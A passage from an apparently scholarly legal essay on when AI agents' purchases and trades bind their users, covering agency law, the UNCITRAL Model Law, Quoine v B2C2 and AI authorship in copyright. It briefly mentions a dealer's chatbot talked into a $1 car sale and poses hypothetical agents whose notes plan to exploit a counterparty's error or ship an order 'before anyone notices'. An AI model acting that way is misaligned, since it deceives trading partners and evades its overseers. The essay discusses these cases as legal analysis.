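The best-known case about an automated promise was not decided under these statutes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew at the full fare and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

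In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood the airline to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

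The decision binds no other court, and it was about negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone relies. Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. The type of claim hardly affected the sum Moffatt received, but it could matter a great deal to the towel supplier. A misrepresentation claim might cover the cost of packing and shipping 10,000 towels, while a contract claim also covers the supplier's lost profit.

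More recent litigation over shopping agents has not filled this gap. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026), the Ninth Circuit treated the shopping assistant as the user's tool, as UETA does. But the court was interpreting a hacking statute and did not decide when an agent's purchase binds a customer.

### What agency law would change

A hotel that buys through a human clerk has more protection. Under agency law, the clerk can bind the hotel mainly by having actual or apparent authority. The clerk has *actual authority* if they reasonably believe, from what the hotel has said or done, that the hotel wants them to make the purchase. They have *apparent authority* if the seller reasonably believes the clerk is authorized and that belief comes from something the hotel said or did.

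Suppose the hotel told the clerk to buy 100 towels and the clerk ordered 10,000. The clerk had no actual authority for that order. A new supplier might rely on apparent authority if the manager had written, "Our clerk handles all linen purchases." A supplier that had sold the hotel 100 towels at a time for two years would have more difficulty relying on it, because a reasonable seller with that history would probably have checked the order.

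Software cannot be an agent in this sense. Agency is a relationship between persons who consent to it and owe each other duties, and a program can neither consent nor owe duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) describes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. A program's malfunction has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated it.

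Oddly, the same unauthorized order might therefore bind the hotel if software placed it but not if a clerk did. Samir Chopra and Laurence White favour applying agency law to such systems in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Lauren Scholz proposes in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) that courts treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them. Neither proposal requires a court to find that the software has a mind.

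Actual authority is harder to apply to AI agents than apparent authority, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A court could instead ask what a sensible person would have understood from the same instructions. For the hotel's agent, the court would read the hotel's messages and any spending limit in the deployer's prompt. The supplier never sees those instructions, so it would usually rely on apparent authority, which depends on the hotel's conduct and the supplier's beliefs. In December 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer had put the chatbot on its website to deal with customers, but no reasonable customer could have believed it had authority to make that sale.

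The proposal leaves a gap, because a clerk who claims authority they lack may have to compensate the supplier, but an AI agent has no money to do so. If the contract doesn't bind the hotel, the supplier bears the loss unless it has a claim against someone else, such as the deployer. Vicarious liability, which covers when an employer pays for harm an employee causes at work, is a separate matter.

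Under agency law, the supplier could also argue *ratification*, by which someone who learns of an unauthorized contract and accepts its benefits may become bound by it. If the hotel discovers the order and puts the towels in its rooms, it will struggle to argue that the purchase was not its own. It should promptly tell the supplier that it rejects the order, and it should leave the boxes closed.

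### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which was written with AI in mind, and the General Assembly commended it to all states that December. The Model Law has ten short articles that states can enact, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. Four of the articles matter most to the hotel.

Article 1 covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review or intervention, whether it operates in a "deterministic or non-deterministic manner". The guide wrongly treats "deterministic" and "rule-based" as the same, but this doesn't matter here because the article covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. The guide is more helpful when it distinguishes systems that perform predefined actions from systems that pursue predefined objectives.

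Article 7 attributes the system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes them to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide recommends an objective test, with factors including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know about each step. The hotel used the agent to buy supplies, so the towel order is attributed to the hotel. Attribution would be less clear if the hotel had installed the agent only to run the ventilation and it had started buying linen.

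The hotel might argue that the order should count as the deployer's, because the deployer also controlled some of the settings. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, since the towels were for the hotel and ordered in its name. The article does not affect any claim the hotel may have against the deployer for supplying a bad agent.

Article 7(3) prevents the hotel from denying attribution solely because the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for deciding what a user intends or knows when an automated system acts. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, much as the drafters of UETA had done. UNCITRAL left the question to judges because legal requirements vary so much.

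Article 8 offers the hotel a possible escape. It is optional, so a state can enact the Model Law without it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier cannot rely on the order if both of these conditions hold:

- The hotel could not reasonably have expected the order.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it.

A regular supplier should probably have known that the hotel didn't expect this order, because its own records showed order after order for 100 towels. This is true even though its computer accepted the order while everyone was asleep, since the second condition covers what the supplier ought to have known. A new supplier with no idea of the hotel's size could rely on the order, however unexpected it was to the hotel. If Article 8 applies, the hotel owes nothing for the 10,000 towels, but the order doesn't become one for 100.

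Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law solely on the ground that it used an automated system, and the guide extends this to breach of contract. So once the towel contract binds the hotel, the hotel cannot refuse to pay solely because it used an agent.

A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it, so American courts would still start with UETA. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UNCITRAL text along with UNCITRAL's other recent model laws. In July 2026, UNCITRAL included automated contracting in its plans for future work.

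Businesses can write similar rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

### What a user can expect an agent to get wrong

Article 8 depends partly on which errors a user could reasonably expect, and one published trial gives some idea of them. In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and negotiated with customers, while Andon's staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. A later phase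 with newer models did better but still produced some strange agreements.

| What the agent did | Likely effect if the shop were an ordinary business |
|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | The sales stand, since buyers seldom know what a seller paid |
| Let customers talk it into discounts and gave some goods away | The discounts and completed gifts probably stand, as if a generous clerk had agreed to them |
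| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | The shop probably bears the loss, because the instruction was its own |
| Offered someone a security job at $10 an hour (later phase) | The shop could not lawfully pay that wage, which was below California's minimum |

Most of these were bad bargains of a kind that contract law does not ordinarily undo. In the later phase, the agents also favored fixing a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later, until someone pointed out a 1958 federal law against onion futures. Even if such a deal were attributed to the shop, it would be unenforceable because it is illegal.

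The towel supplier might argue that, after trials like this, every business knows agents make odd deals, so the hotel could have expected anything. That description is too wide, for the same reason that "an AI agent injures somebody" is too wide in a product liability case. If courts accepted it, article 8 would almost never apply. A court should ask whether the hotel could have expected an order of roughly this size, given its instructions and what it knew about the agent. If the deployer had warned that the agent sometimes added zeros to quantities, the hotel would have a weaker case against the supplier.

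### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would give consumers a right to use shopping agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Large online platforms would have to let registered agents from other companies act for users on the same terms as the users themselves. A platform could still exclude an agent for security reasons, but it would have to report the exclusion to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

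The bill borrows the half of agency law that covers an agent's duties to the person it acts for. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, which summarises the June discussion draft, lists duties much like those of a human agent. The software must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep a record of what it does. Its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure it complies, and no contract can waive these duties.

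The bill omits the other half of agency law, the power to bind. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that it does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss if the agent makes an error. Their example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The provider may have broken its duty to the user, but the hotel may still be entitled to its money. The June draft would have the FTC develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". That postpones the question of who bears the loss, and it addresses sellers' losses before the consumer's.

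The bill would probably not help the hotel in any case, because Warner's office says it gives individuals a right to appoint agents. A guest who asked a shopping agent for two towels and received 200 would have a better claim to the bill's protection.

### Whether the hotel should be bound

The regimes differ most when the seller has reason to notice that something is wrong. The table omits the law of mistake and assumes the new supplier knows nothing about the hotel's size.

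| | Regular supplier, 10,000 towels | New supplier, 10,000 towels | Regular supplier, 130 towels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | Binds the hotel | Binds the hotel | Binds the hotel |
| Agency rules, if courts borrowed them | Probably does not bind | Binds if the hotel presented the agent as its buyer | Probably binds |
| Model Law without article 8 | Binds the hotel | Binds the hotel | Binds the hotel |
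| Model Law with article 8 | Probably does not bind | Binds the hotel | Binds the hotel |

Article 8 and apparent authority lead to nearly the same results because both protect only a supplier whose reliance was reasonable. But under agency law the supplier must first show that the hotel said or did something that suggested authority, whereas under the Model Law the supplier must first show only that the hotel used the system for purchasing.

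Even a binding order need not cost the hotel $50,000. If the hotel refuses delivery, American sales law usually gives the supplier its loss and not the whole price. Suppose the supplier resells the towels for $4.40 each and spends $1,000 doing so. Its loss is

10,000 × ($5.00 − $4.40) + $1,000 = $7,000.

A supplier with plenty of stock might claim its lost profit instead. It can demand the full price mainly if the hotel accepts the towels, or if nobody else will buy them at a reasonable price, perhaps because they are embroidered with the hotel's name.

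The hotel should normally be bound. It chose to buy through an agent, it gets the savings, and it can set a spending limit, while the supplier can't see the agent's instructions. If hotels could disown any order that turned out badly, they would have little reason to set limits, and sellers would have to confirm even routine orders with a person.

The regular supplier has a much weaker case for holding the hotel to the order. It could have prevented the dispute at almost no cost by sending an automatic message asking "Did you mean 10,000?" A rule that always binds the hotel gives a supplier that notices an absurd order a reason to ship it quickly. Article 8 gives the supplier a reason to ask, but still holds the hotel to ordinary errors such as an order for 130.

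Some of those who prepared the Model Law thought a separate rule unnecessary, and even undesirable if it interfered with national contract law. Their concern is reasonable, because if a clerk had typed the extra zeros, the hotel would have had to rely on the law of mistake, and a buyer should not get a better deal just by replacing the clerk with software. The objection is less serious in countries where the law of mistake already releases a buyer whose seller should have noticed the error, since article 8 adds little there. It is more serious where the law requires proof that the seller actually knew, because article 8 would then favour buyers who automate.

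## Contract: undoing a bargain made by mistake

Even if the agent's order for 10,000 towels counts as the hotel's own, the hotel may escape the contract by proving a mistake. Courts rarely allow this, because sellers could not rely on orders if buyers could cancel by saying they had meant something else. When only one party is mistaken (*unilateral mistake*), the result depends mainly on what the other party knew.

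In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal set out the rule and applied it to two trading programs. The mistake must normally concern a fundamental term of the contract, such as the price.

- At common law, the other party must actually have known of the mistake, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge. The contract is then *void*, as if it had never existed.
- In equity, a body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, it is enough that a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known. That party must also have acted unconscionably. The contract is then *voidable*, so it stands until the mistaken party has it set aside, and a court can refuse to do so to protect an innocent third party.

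English courts seem to recognise only the common-law rule. They applied it in *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), where sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The negotiations and the custom of the trade showed that the buyer must have noticed the mistake, so the buyer could not enforce the contract.

At common law, a mistake about the surrounding facts is not enough to undo a contract. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee settled a shipping debt after calculating it from the wrong unloading date. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

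### How one ether came to cost ten bitcoin

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98% of the exchange's market-making, which means continually offering to buy and sell so that other traders have someone to deal with. Its Quoter Program priced these offers using data from other exchanges.

B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold, in case there were too few orders. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

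1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost its outside data and stopped placing new orders. Nobody received a warning because the notification setting was off.
2. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the existing orders.
3. On the night of April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining prices that two traders who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.
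4. B2C2's software had too few orders to work from and used its fallback price. Its offers were soon the cheapest left.
5. The exchange matched the orders in 13 trades, each at 10 bitcoin or very slightly less. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, around 250 times the market rate.

At the earlier market price, the ether would have cost

309 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoin.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that the two borrowers had been mistaken about the price. The court assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on its customers' mistake. Quoine lost this part of the case at trial and, by four judges to one, on appeal.

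### What the programmer knew

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, held that the borrowers had been mistaken about the circumstances, not about a term of the contract. Both sides' programs had worked as written, and the prices were the result. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, a mistake like the one about the unloading date in *Statoil*. The common-law defence therefore failed. The majority left open whether equity covers a wider range of mistakes, so it went on to consider what B2C2 had known.

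No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge had compared the software to a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on. But a trading program acts long after someone has decided how it should behave, so the judge looked to the programmer, and the majority agreed. They reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has told it to do, so a court can work backwards from the trade to the programmer's state of mind.

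The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made. Someone who learns of a fault during that time and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent when they wrote it. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They did not expect programmers to foresee the exact mistake.

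The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen had first chosen a very high price, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He wanted the software to keep running when orders were scarce, and to protect B2C2 if a trade took place in strange conditions. He thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in detail how it might happen. The email did not help Quoine because the contracts already existed by then.

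### What a reasonable trader would have thought

Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He agreed that the borrowers had not been mistaken about a term, but he would have set the trades aside in equity.

Mance objected that the majority's test left out market conditions on the night of the trades, which would normally be central evidence. A person who saw a bid of 10 bitcoin for one ether would have checked other exchanges and realised something had broken. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally.

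Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the trades were anything but a fundamental error. To him the answer was clearly no, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and had reported a breakdown as soon as it saw the trades. Nobody had argued that reversing them would harm B2C2 or an innocent third party. Quoine's carelessness did not change his view, because a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same error.

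The majority thought this test artificial. It reasoned that the parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody checked the terms before a trade was made, and that a court should not add such a check afterwards. This is a serious argument when both sides are professionals who could have negotiated a right to cancel absurd trades. Quoine had published a notice reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not drawn enough attention to it.

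The dissent is still more persuasive about knowledge. Hardly any programmer will believe that only mistaken people could accept a price, so the majority's test will almost never help the mistaken party. A human trader who accepted the same bid while watching the market would probably have lost. Leaving the decision to software should not put B2C2 in a better position.

### Which steps need a programmer

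The majority's reasoning worked because somebody had typed in the price and could explain it in court.

| Step in the majority's reasoning | Assumption | If a trained model had set the price |
|---|---|---|
| The programs worked as intended, so nobody was mistaken about the price | Specification | Nobody had set down the right price |
| The court works back from the trade to the programmer | Tracing | Nobody had chosen 10 bitcoin |
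| The court asks whether the programmer expected only mistaken traders to accept | Foresight | The developer may never have expected the offer |
| The court considers what people learned while the program ran | None of these | The step still works |

The majority reduced the foresight required by asking only about a type of mistake. They could not similarly relax the need to trace the price to the programmer's reasons for choosing it, because if nobody chose the price, there are no such reasons to find.

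The court attributed all this to determinism. It defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, then treated that as meaning that the program does just what its programmer intended. B2C2's software had both properties, but a trained model with fixed weights and no random sampling may be deterministic without doing just what its programmer intended.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) draws the same line as the court, classifying a neural network as deterministic if its weights stay fixed after training and as non-deterministic if it keeps learning in use. If courts adopted that classification, *Quoine* would cover many of the trained models now in use, and judges would have to examine a developer's state of mind to explain a price the developer never chose. It would be better to limit the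 majority's rule to behaviour that somebody specified.

The law firm Kingsley Napley came closer to this distinction when it commented on the trial decision, saying the case might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. The trial judge also expected the law to develop when courts had to deal with artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### Replacing B2C2's program with a learned agent

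Suppose B2C2 had bought a trading agent that another company, the deployer, had built on a trained model. In simulated markets, the agent had earned higher rewards by raising its prices when orders were scarce. On April 19, it offered ether at 10 bitcoin, a price nobody had given it.

Brokers began connecting such AI agents to their platforms in early 2026, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Robinhood, one of those brokers, told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do. That position addresses whether the broker or the customer should bear a loss, but not whether a court should let the trader on the other side keep a windfall.

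The deployer can't explain why the agent chose 10 bitcoin, but it may have useful test results. Suppose the agent made 200 test sales at more than 50 times the market price, and the buyer's system had failed in 198 of them. A deployer that saw these figures would have known that buyers almost never accept such offers except by mistake. Because of the other two sales, the evidence would not meet a strict reading of the majority's "only ever" test, but 99% should be enough for any sensible version of it.

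The harder problem is attributing the deployer's knowledge to B2C2, which may never have seen the results. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, raises a similar objection even for conventional software. The programmer of an off-the-shelf product may know nothing about the trade, while the customer may have chosen the product because it exploits other people's errors. Dhanoa would therefore also consider what the contracting party knew, just as a court interpreting a contract would look beyond the intentions of the lawyer who drafted it. The distinction made little difference in *Quoine* because the programmer was also a director of B2C2.

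The majority's rule already covers **the operator's knowledge while the agent runs**, and needs no change for a learned system. If an alert had woken Boonen after the fourth trade, and he had left the agent running to exploit the breakdown, the last nine trades would have been much easier to challenge. But trades happen in milliseconds, often with nobody watching, and a rule based only on what people saw would reward companies for not monitoring their agents, as it would with hacking offences.

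The agent might record in its reasoning that the price is 250 times the market rate, that the buyer's system has probably failed, and that it should sell as much as possible. A court could treat that note as B2C2's own knowledge. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) records a suggestion that automated systems' ability to process more data than any person could might affect what a party "knows".

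Attributing an agent's reasoning to its user is less troubling here than in a hacking prosecution, because the user only has to give back a windfall. But the agent's written reasoning may not explain why it acted, and a trader could avoid the rule by choosing an agent that keeps no such record. Hoffman argues in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that *Quoine* was relatively easy because the program was deterministic, so anyone could reconstruct its answer, and that today's agents are very different.

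Mance's test is objective. The court needs to know only what happened and what a reasonable trader would have made of it, so the test works whether a price was typed in, learned by a system or chosen by a person. The test also prevents a company from improving its legal position by using a system that nobody can explain.

Its main drawback is uncertainty, because somebody has to decide the cases between a price 250 times the market rate, which is absurd, and one 5% above it, which is not. Markets can also move sharply while every program follows its instructions. In the flash crash of May 2010, which Dhanoa describes, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 9% within minutes. Courts should let most such trades stand, because a reasonable trader could explain the price without assuming that a system had broken.

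Undoing a contract can also harm third parties. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin. This is a good reason to make such contracts voidable instead of void, so that a court can protect later buyers.

The objective test seems the best general rule, with the other three sources of knowledge as evidence where they exist. Many published proposals move partly towards it. Tan expects claimants to struggle to prove actual knowledge when the other side uses an opaque system, and considers broadening the definitions of constructive knowledge and unconscionable conduct. That would be easier in Singapore than in England, where the equitable rule may not exist. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms did not address the problem because it excluded contract law (Bird & Bird, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce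 publishes consultation on its Legal Statement*).

In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi would treat an unintended result as a mistake and bind the software's user unless the other party knew of the mistake. This divides the risk fairly when a person is on the other side, but if that party also uses software, the court still has to decide what counts as knowing. In UNCITRAL's discussions, some participants wanted the operator to bear the risk of the system's operation, while others thought erroneous output was a matter for the existing law of mistake. The optional article 8 of the later Model Law is closer to an objective test because it covers what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known.

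### The towel order

In the towel case, the hotel that used the agent is the mistaken party, so the court has to ask what the supplier knew. How the agent reached the number 10,000 matters mainly to whether there was a mistake of the right kind.

Quantity is a term of the contract, but the supplier could argue from *Quoine* that the hotel was mistaken only about how its own software would behave. The hotel would have a good answer if a programmer had accidentally typed 10,000 into the midnight towel program, because it would have believed that the program was offering to buy 100. With the agent, much depends on the instructions. If the manager wrote "order the usual 100", the order plainly differed from what the hotel meant to offer. But if the manager wrote "keep us stocked", the hotel left the quantity to the agent, and its complaint looks more like regret about delegating the decision.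 Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that a buying agent may exceed its intended authority while filling gaps in its instructions.

Suppose the supplier uses a conventional program that accepts any order for goods in stock. Under the majority's approach, the court would ask whether the programmer knew that only a mistaken customer would order 10,000 towels, and meant to profit from it. The programmer almost certainly did not, since a hotel chain might order that many. The hotel would lose unless someone at the supplier noticed the mistake before the program accepted the order. If the program accepted it at 2 a.m., an employee who noticed the mistake at 8 a.m. and hurried the towels onto a lorry would have noticed too late to affect the contract. Under Mance's approach, that employee's reaction would be good evidence that the error was obvious.

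Even so, the hotel's case is weaker than Quoine's was. The price is normal, and the hotel would receive towels worth roughly what it paid. Only the quantity is absurd, and a seller would need to know something about the buyer to see that. If the hotel has 80 rooms, the order comes to 125 new towels per room, which its regular supplier should notice but a new one might not.

The hotel may have a better chance under American law. Under section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which Dhanoa quotes, a mistake about a "basic assumption" can let a party undo a contract, even if the mistake does not concern a term. The mistake must materially affect the exchange to the mistaken party's disadvantage. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake or have caused it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The regular supplier's records gave it reason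 to know of the hotel's mistake.

The hotel cannot use this rule if it bore the risk of the mistake. Under section 154, it bore that risk if the contract assigned the risk to it, if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk on it. Dhanoa recommends asking first who bore the risk when software makes a contract. The supplier would argue that the hotel did, because it knew agents can make odd purchases. That argument is too broad for the same reason as under article 8, but it would be much stronger if the deployer had provided a spending limit and the hotel had switched it off.

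If the supplier also used a learned agent, its log might contain a note that this customer normally buys 100 towels and that the order should go out before anyone notices. The note would be the hotel's best evidence on any objective test. It would help less under the majority's rule if nobody at the supplier had read it, although it would show that the supplier's system had the facts that would have led a careful employee to query the order.

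## Copyright: who is the author of what a model produces

Fourth, the hotel's agent published a brochure that night. Most of the sentences were new, but one passage repeated a photographer's text, and the photographer will want to know who has to pay for it. The hotel will want to know whether it can stop a rival from copying the new sentences.

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy and distribute a work, and it normally belongs first to the author or the author's employer. It protects *expression* (the particular words or picture) but not the idea behind it. Anyone can advertise a quiet hotel beside a lake, but copying another hotel's paragraph about the lake may infringe copyright. When a machine helped make a work, courts have therefore looked for a person whose choices produced the expression.

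### Photographs and arcade games

In 1882, Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in New York. A lithographic company sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies without permission. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera only reproduces what is in front of it. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and found for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted.

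The decision was narrower than its reputation suggests, because the Court accepted that the company's argument might be right about "the ordinary production of a photograph" and left that point undecided. The Court also relied on *Nottage v Jackson*, an 1883 English case about a photograph of the Australian cricket team. A London firm had arranged the photograph with the team's captain and sent an employee to take it. The English judges held that the employee, not the firm, was the author.

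The English High Court looked for the same kind of connection in software in *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006). Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money and sued the makers of two other pool games. Pocket Money's designer, David Jones, had drawn the table, balls and cue, and had written a program that combined these images into each frame on the screen. The player also affected what appeared by turning a knob to aim the cue and pressing a button to set the force of the shot.

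Mr Justice Kitchin held that Jones was the author of the frames because he had devised the look of each element and "the rules and logic by which each frame is generated". Kitchin found that the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour, writing that "all he has done is to play the game".

Jones could not have known which frames a given player would produce, so the foresight assumption hardly held. The tracing assumption held very well, because he had drawn all the pictures in every frame and written the rules that positioned them.

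### The British rule for works with no human author

Kitchin did not have to decide whether Jones or his program had created the frames, because a British statute led to the same answer either way. For works that a computer generates without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years. Ministers wanted to encourage investment in artificial intelligence and had in mind works such as weather maps and the output of expert systems, an early form of AI.

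This is a rule of attribution, like the rules that treat the towel order as the hotel's, and on its face it doesn't require anyone to trace where the expression came from. The London firm in *Nottage*, which organised the photograph but did not compose it, might well have qualified under it.

In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government expects the author of a general-purpose model's output usually to be the person who entered the prompt. That is a sensible reading of "arrangements", but *Nova* gives it only limited support. Jones qualified as the author because he had written the rules, while the player, whose position most resembles a prompter's, did not qualify. The best way to distinguish a prompter from the player is that a prompter sets out to have a text or picture made, rather than just to win a game.

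A more serious difficulty is that section 9(3) applies only to original works. Since 1988, courts have come to require that an original work be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect that person's creative choices. A work without a human author seems unable to meet that test. The UK Government acknowledges the apparent contradiction but doubts that a court would hold that the section can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect.

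In March 2026 the government proposed removing the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. In its online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions on the subject opposed keeping the protection. That summer, RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* described removal as likely, but it had not yet happened. Repeal would not affect copyright in works that people create with AI assistance, or the separate protection for sound recordings, which requires no human creativity and covers, for example, a recording of birdsong.

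### Why nobody chose the words

A model's developer is in a different position from Jones, because its staff trained the model but did not devise the rules and logic for a sentence about a hotel.

The user's request doesn't settle the wording either. Suppose a manager asks for a 300-word brochure, and at 60 points in the text the model has two equally likely ways to continue. The number of possible brochures is

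2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18,

or more than a billion billion, and all of them may answer the request. Real choices are not so evenly balanced or so independent of one another, but the number would still be enormous. The request explains why the text is about a hotel, but not why it calls the lake "unhurried" when "still" would have done.

### The Copyright Office on prompts and control

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is the main American statement on the subject. The Office concluded that existing law is adequate and that using AI as an aid does not deprive a human author of protection. But it found that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output, because they convey ideas and the system largely determines their expression.

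The Copyright Office drew on disputes between people who commission work and people who carry it out. In one, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data. She was not an author of the program, because she only described what she wanted and wrote none of the code. In another, a man who gave a printer detailed instructions for rescaling and relabeling some maps was the author, because the printer only transcribed his expression. The Office considers prompters today more like the woman, although AI systems might someday follow instructions so closely that their own contribution becomes mechanical.

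To illustrate the point, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of photographic terms. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The system also generated details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different cat.

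The U.S. Copyright Office treats variation between outputs as a further sign that the user lacks control, but details the user never specified are better evidence. Midjourney, an image generator, lets users fix the number that starts its random process, and the same prompt then returns nearly the same picture. A user who does this with a prompt for "a cat" still hasn't chosen the cat's breed. Jackson Pollock could not have repeated one of his drip paintings exactly, yet the Office accepts that he was their author because he chose the colours and layers and placed the paint with his own movements. Courts should therefore consider how much of the expression a person determined rather than whether the output is repeatable.

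### Thaler and Allen

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested whether copyright requires a human author. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* explains that Thaler applied in 2019 to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023.

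The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), relying on the text of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. These provisions make sense only if authors are human. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The ruling therefore stands, but it is not a Supreme Court precedent. Because Thaler had disclaimed any part in making the picture, the case did not settle how much a person must contribute.

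*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that issue directly. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the process:

1. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four images.
2. He chose one image and had Midjourney generate variations on it.
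3. He accepted one of the variations, corrected details in Photoshop and increased the resolution.

The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined and sued in 2024. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that his prompts easily meet the originality standard and that using AI is no different from using a camera. The Office replies that the law protects expression, not effort, and that a collector who rejects several versions of a commissioned painting doesn't become the painter. Law360's page tracking the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June 2026.

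A victory for the Office might settle less than it seems to. The court will interpret the Copyright Act for itself, but the Office argues that the court should defer to the agency's findings of fact. The record also contains little evidence of the most important fact, because Allen refused to disclose his prompts and described them only in general terms.

### The best case on each side

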